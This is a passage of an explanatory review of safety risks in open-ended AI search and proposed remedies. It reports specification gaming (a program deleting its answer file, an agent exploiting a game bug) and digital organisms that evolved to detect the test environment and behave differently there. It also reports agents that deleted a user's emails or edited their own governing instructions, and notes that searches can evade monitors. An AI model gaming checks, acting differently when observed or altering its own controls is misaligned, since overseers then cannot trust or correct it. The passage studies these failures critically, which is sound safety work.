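Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Ideal objective:** what the designer wants, which normally includes not harming anyone.
- **Explicit incentives:** what the search rewards.
- **Agent incentives:** what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

In ordinary optimisation, designers usually reward what they want directly, such as accuracy in a classifier. In open-ended search, the reward is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something useful. A designer who hopes for intelligent agents might reward only survival and reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to someone who regulates an economy or hands out research funds.

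Their main example is biological evolution, which they treat as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence. Evolution rewards organisms for surviving and reproducing, but people pursue things that helped their ancestors reproduce, such as food and sex, and these drives no longer match the reward well. For example, people use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

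Work on AI safety usually treats such a gap as a failure. In the standard thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes over the planet's resources to do so, even though it could understand that the goal is trivial. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that for humans the gap has been welcome. Love, justice and creativity would all look inefficient to a society that cared only about reproduction. People have been able to reflect on where their desires came from and decide to pursue something better, and a designer might want agents that can do the same.

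This is a good argument against assuming that every divergence is bad, but it is weak evidence that divergence is safe. People judge human values by human standards, so they naturally approve of them. The designer of an open-ended search is in evolution's position, and birth control is a failure when measured by reproduction. Divergence helps the designer only if it happens to move the agents closer to the ideal objective. Suppose a designer wants helpful robots but rewards them for holding people's attention. The robots could diverge from that reward by coming to care about people or by coming to care about making noise, and only the first would bring them closer to what the designer wants.

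Ecoffet and colleagues mention one reason for optimism, which is that capable agents might reason their way to the same moral conclusions as people if some moral claims are objectively true. Philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist, and an agent could recognise one without acting on it. Ecoffet and colleagues also accept that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of ability can be combined with any goal, has fairly strong philosophical support.

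### Can anyone predict or steer the outcome?

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life started again from the beginning, human-level intelligence would probably not reappear. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the evidence is still mixed on how repeatable evolution is.

Attempts to steer biological systems have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production created "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeders could inspect each animal and decide whether it should reproduce, whereas nobody could do that with the toads after their release. If the comparison carries over to AI, shaping agents after a search has produced them may be easier than predicting how they will affect a larger system.

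To measure how predictable a search is, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running it for a while, copying its state and continuing each copy with a different random seed. The further apart the final results are, the more they depend on chance. In the Core War experiments described earlier, independent searches grew more alike in behaviour, so general features of a search's results may be predictable even when the individual programs are not.

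### Loopholes in digital evolution

Researchers have known for decades that evolving programs find unintended ways to score well. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts, including these cases of specification gaming:

| What researchers wanted | What the search rewarded | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that travel over land | Average speed over ten seconds | Tall, stiff bodies that fell over |
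| Creatures that jump | Height reached by the block that started lowest | A long pole that kicked off and flipped over |
| A program that sorts numbers | Output with no numbers out of order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| A program that produces the right output | Similarity to a stored answer file | A program that deleted the file |
| Networks that learn which food is poisonous | Eating food and avoiding poison | Networks that ate every other item, because food and poison alternated |
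| Brakes that stop aircraft gently | Low force on the aircraft | A force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero |

The program that deleted the answer file also caused the other candidates in the population to get perfect scores, because the test treated a missing file as a perfect match.

In the most worrying case for safety, Charles Ofria was trying to stop self-copying digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves when they received them.

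Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main environment. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing any organism that became faster than its ancestors. No organism had to understand the test to evade it, because organisms that didn't slow down during the test were deleted, leaving those that did.

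Two further cases involved MAP-Elites. In one, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the robot only to push a box around. The search found a way of hitting the box that forced the gripper open and wedged the box inside. In the other, the archive for the six-legged robot included a cell for gaits in which no foot touches the ground. The researchers assumed it would stay empty, but the search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Both results were harmless, but they show that disabling a part or assuming a cell is unreachable does not reliably rule out a behaviour.

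These accounts can't show how common the problem is, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 from 90 submissions. Researchers may also under-report it. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, notes that they usually patch a faulty reward by trial and error before the main experiment, then leave the failures out of the paper. In a simulator, a failed trial wastes little more than time, but trial and error would be a dangerous way to develop a robot that works around people.

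Most of the cases in the table come from searches with a fixed measure of success, so they are evidence about optimisation in general and don't show that open-ended search is worse.

### Does unpredictability mean danger?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an opinion paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that open-ended AI brings its own risks. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, under which an observer who has stopped studying a system finds its later products ever harder to predict. They conclude that nobody can know in advance whether these products will be safe.

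They define the risk of a future product A, for an observer with the knowledge available at time t, as its expected harm:

Rₜ(A) = E[harm of A | what the observer knows at time t]

A product is acceptable if this risk is at most some limit ε. A safety check fails over time if one product is within the limit but a later one exceeds it. For example, a search for new scientific results might produce a harmless discovery this year and, next year, one that helps people make a biological weapon.

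This failure is possible, but it doesn't follow from novelty. Suppose a system picks a molecule at random from a list of 100, one of which is poisonous. A later version picks from 10,000, of which 100 are poisonous. Any particular molecule is now a hundred times less likely to be picked, but the chance of picking a poisonous one is still 1%. A system that invents chess problems could keep surprising people forever without hurting anyone. Some harm is also easy to predict, such as what the paperclip maker would do with more metal.

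Unpredictability weakens the evidence that a system is safe. The share of poisons is known in the molecule example, but not in a real search that has moved on to a new class of molecules. Statistical tests can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate, but that limit holds only while the system and its tasks stay the same, so a system that rewrites itself would need new tests after each rewrite.

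Sheth and colleagues also contrast open-ended AI with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting what an agent will do. But often they can predict only that the score will rise. When researchers trained an agent to score points in the Atari game *Q\*bert*, it found a bug unknown to the team. After the agent completed the first level in a particular way, the game failed to move on and kept awarding points. The best known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The difference is therefore one of degree, since open-ended search can also change the problems and the standard of success, which leaves observers less to rely on.

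### Values that drift and causes that are hard to trace

A system that passes an alignment test may later change so that the result no longer holds. Sheth and colleagues therefore call for repeated tests, though they accept that novelty and learnability alone do not imply such drift. The measured declines in self-evolving agents, described earlier, are better evidence that such drift can occur.

Sheth and colleagues take their examples from news and industry reports about OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent. In one, the agent had an instruction to ask before acting on a user's emails. When its working memory filled up, it shortened its record of the conversation, lost that instruction and began deleting emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely. In another, an agent set up a nightly task that added instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

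In the email case, the agent lost a safety rule while working on an ordinary task, without any search for novelty. More reliable storage of instructions might have prevented this. The second case is closer to the concern about open-ended AI because the agent changed the instructions that were supposed to control it. Neither case shows how often such failures happen.

Drift can also arise when several agents interact. Sheth and colleagues argue that a group can settle into harmful behaviour even if each member seems well aligned on its own. Evaluators would then have to test the group as well as its members.

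When something goes wrong, the cause may be hard to find. Small early differences can grow over thousands of rounds, so a second run may never reach the same result. Rerunning the search with one early step changed doesn't isolate that step's effect either, because everything afterwards may change too.

If developers save every candidate, parent and random seed, they can trace a program's ancestry, as Mouret and Clune did for elites in a MAP-Elites archive. They can often replay a search exactly if it runs entirely in a simulator. Replaying it is much harder if the search depends on people, websites or a language model that its provider keeps updating.

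A complete record still might not explain how the final product works. Ecoffet and colleagues expect some open-ended searches to invent new kinds of neural network, but most tools for interpreting networks are designed for particular existing kinds. They compare the task to understanding the brain, which neuroscientists have studied for a long time and still don't fully understand.

### Speed, novelty and safety

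Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Speed is how quickly a system produces new things, and novelty is how original those things are.

The example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the collection. These figures fit the idea that growth outpaced security work, but they don't establish a necessary trade-off between the two. Showing one would require at least comparing the collection with a similar one that grew more slowly, or with the same one after its owners had put more effort into checking skills.

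A strict trade-off also holds only for a system that is already as fast, original and safe as it can be, and most systems probably aren't. In the program-repair experiment, storing the answer file where candidates couldn't delete it would have made the search both safer and more productive, because the search would have stopped rewarding broken programs.

Ecoffet and colleagues explore the same tension by imagining two societies that want to develop a certain technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists study and share, and progress suffers badly. Real societies also have options between these extremes. Security researchers, for instance, often report a flaw privately before they publish it, which temporarily restricts one kind of information without restricting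 the rest of the field.

Some trade-offs are still likely, since careful tests take time and every forbidden region reduces what a search can explore. Sheth and colleagues recommend that developers choose the balance openly and adapt it to the use, which is sensible whether or not the triangle is a law. A search for computer art, for example, can take more risks than one for medicines.

### The case for leaving the search alone

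Sheth and colleagues also respond to three opposing views. One is that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. They reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer, less restricted one.

Experiments with small robots that could flash a blue light support this caution. Lehman and colleagues report that, in conditions meant to favour altruism, robots evolved to signal where they had found food. But some competing robots evolved to flash the light at poison. Others lit up at the food and then drove behind it, which hid the light from their rivals. What evolved depended on the conditions, so a designer who relies on cooperation still has to create and maintain conditions that favour it.

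Another view is that open-ended methods make systems safer by preparing them for the unforeseen. In one version of this view, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that optimisation works well for "known unknowns", where the goal and the possible situations are clear, but can't prepare an agent for situations that nobody included in the problem. Evolution copes with such situations partly because it keeps producing varied organisms, some of which happen to suit the new conditions.

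SMERL's varied policies offer some support, since they helped robots withstand moderate pushes that training had not included, though not the strongest ones. Evolution's record is weaker support, because life as a whole survived while most species died out, and that is a poor model for a hospital robot or a power grid. Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can make systems more robust, but reply that these methods can also produce failures that are harder to predict. Both points can be true, and a search for varied attacks, for instance, can run in isolation and help protect a model that never changes itself.

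Hughes and colleagues suggest a related approach to problems that nobody can foresee, in which people and AI systems together adapt to each safety failure and become stronger as a result. This could work well for failures that people notice and can recover from, but not for a first failure that is irreversible.

A more sceptical view is that constraints on open-ended systems will either fail or destroy what makes the systems useful, and that caution delays valuable discoveries. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict development broadly, and that finding risks early could prevent heavier regulation later. This reply answers the worry about delay better than the worry that constraints won't work. But they also say that developers must address the risks before further development, which would be a broad restriction if no adequate remedy exists.

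### Keeping a search away from danger

Researchers have proposed remedies for each of the main risks:

| Risk | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| The search tries something harmful | Forbidden cells, minimal criteria, staying near safe behaviour |
| Its results are useless or unwanted | Guidance from people or models |
| Its results become too complex to check | Limits on complexity |
| Its behaviour drifts | Regular measurement of drift |
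| A failure spreads or is hard to trace | Sandboxes and recorded family lines |

Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing the idea of forbidden cells with a task called selective discovery. It uses a version of MAP-Elites that evolves pictures, with one cell for each kind of object. The search receives one list of objects to draw and another to avoid. It must find good pictures of the objects on the first list without ever producing a good picture of one on the second, and it can control only which elites become parents. In a simpler version, a novelty search must find as many different robot policies as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. They did not run either test.

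The main difficulty is that MAP-Elites has to run a candidate to determine which cell it belongs in. Deleting forbidden candidates afterwards is good enough in a simulator, but too late on a real robot. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is forbidden and the search runs 10,000. It will run about ten forbidden candidates, and the chance of running none is about 1 in 22,000. A filter that catches 99% of them in advance still leaves an almost 10% chance that at least one gets through. The cells must also be based on the right measurements, since a grid based on a gripper's position can't be used to forbid squeezing too hard.

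A minimal criterion is a standard that every candidate must meet to survive or reproduce. POET, for example, filters its courses by difficulty, and its results show that a search can remain productive with such a filter. Sheth and colleagues suggest adding safety standards to systems of this kind, but don't test the idea. Ofria's experiment is closer to a test of a safety filter, because his rule removed any organism that copied itself too fast. The rule failed twice, and worked only after he measured organisms in their normal environment and compared them with their ancestors.

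A search could also stay close to behaviour already known to be safe. It would have to measure closeness by behaviour, because a small change to a policy's parameters can change its behaviour a lot. Lehman warns that a mutated copy of a safe robot controller may not be safe, and in some tasks most mutations break the controller. Some variation operators limit how much behaviour changes, but researchers developed them to make searches more effective, and Lehman only suggests that they might also help with safety.

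The rule also needs a fixed reference point. Suppose engineers have approved walking speeds of up to 1 metre per second, and the search may exceed that limit by up to 0.1. If every accepted gait becomes the new reference, the search can reach 2 metres per second in ten steps. If the reference stays fixed, the search cannot go beyond 1.1 and will eventually run out of new speeds to try. A search can therefore remain open-ended under this rule only if someone keeps checking new behaviour and extending the safe region.

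URSA's user-defined safe states show that a fixed safe region can be practical on real hardware, but such a region suits a robot with a limited range of gaits better than a search meant to run indefinitely. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could judge whether behaviour is close enough to safe when nobody can write a formula for this, but their errors would then determine which behaviours the search could explore.

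### Guidance and limits on complexity

Even a harmless open-ended search may produce little of value. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that could explore all of mathematics but gets stuck on obscure theorems. They regard steering such a system while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem. A good system would also have to show its users unexpected and important results, since they wouldn't know what to look for.

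People can steer a search by choosing which candidates reproduce. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment that combined this with novelty search, in which human input made the search more efficient. They leave open whether it would also make the results safer. In OMNI, a language model picked out interesting tasks, which helped agents learn more, but the experiment didn't measure safety.

Human attention also limits the size of a search. FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing items into bins. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 2,800 hours, or about 69 working weeks. Sheth and colleagues therefore propose having a monitor that uses little compute check every candidate and pass doubtful ones to a better monitor or to a person. If 1% of the candidates reached the person, checking them would take about 28 hours. But this works only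 if the dangerous candidates are among that 1%, and a search can find candidates that get past a monitor just as it can find ones that exploit a reward.

Sheth and colleagues propose, but do not test, a complexity budget, which limits how much each new product may differ from the last so that people have time to understand it. A program that may grow by 20 lines per version can still reach 1,000 lines after 50 versions, so reviewers also need a limit on total size or on how quickly new versions appear. Size is also a poor measure of danger, because deleting the one line that checks a user's permission makes a program shorter and simpler but less secure.

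### Measuring drift

Only one experiment accompanies the proposals on drift. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) monitored a small language model, Qwen3-8B, while it repeatedly revised its own answers to 189 tasks in programming, school mathematics and truthful question answering, with up to 20 rounds of revision per task.

Their drift index compares each new answer with the first one. It combines changes in meaning, in the overall distribution of answers, in structure and in vocabulary:

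drift = 0.38 · meaning + 0.29 · distribution + 0.21 · structure + 0.12 · vocabulary

Each part lies between 0 and 1. If the changes are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, in that order, the drift is about 0.36. The system stops revising if the index exceeds a threshold, which was 0.44 in the experiment. It also stops if an answer breaks all of its explicit rules, such as the rule against making things up, or if quality seems likely to fall back. The results were:

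| Task | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the rule violations involved made-up information. The separate checks on explicit rules showed this more clearly than the drift index, which was on average only slightly higher for truthfulness tasks than for the others.

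Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the same revisions without monitoring, so the experiment can't show whether the monitor improved anything. The low average drift also results partly from the stopping rule. The paper gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks on which the answers settled, 27.5% and 91.5%.

A more basic problem with using the index to measure alignment is that it tracks change rather than harm. Correcting a badly wrong answer can cause a lot of drift, while removing the word "not" from a safety instruction may cause very little. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that low drift is not a sign of safety if the first answer was already harmful. They also warn that a system built to evade the monitor might succeed.

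The experiment covered revised answers to fixed questions, which is far from open-ended search. A search meant to produce new things should move away from its starting point, so this index would eventually stop it even if nothing had gone wrong. A more suitable monitor would let most behaviour change but track the properties that should stay the same, such as whether an agent still refuses harmful requests.

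### Sandboxes and family lines

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no harmful behaviour in its sandboxed agents, but that doesn't show what would have happened without the sandboxes and the record of the agents' lineage.

The program that deleted the answer file shows why the sandbox also has to protect the tests and the other candidates. Ofria's organisms behaved differently in the separate test environment because they could tell it from the normal one, so good behaviour in a sandbox is weak evidence of good behaviour outside it if an agent can tell that it is in one.

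Of these examples, his final solution shows most clearly that recording family lines can work. By comparing organisms with their ancestors, he caught gradual changes that a single test had missed. This worked because he knew exactly which property should stay constant and could measure it continuously. Developers can track an agent's refusal rate or access to files in the same way, but not a kind of harm they haven't thought of.

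Agents that behave well in a simulator can still fail in the real world, where surfaces, objects and people differ from the simulated ones. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to arise when agents move from simulation to the real world. They suggest studying this by evolving walkers with POET in one simulator, then testing them in a second with different or more realistic physics. They didn't carry out this test, and a second simulator would leave out some of the same real-world details as the first. But the test would let researchers count failures before anyone pays to build a robot.
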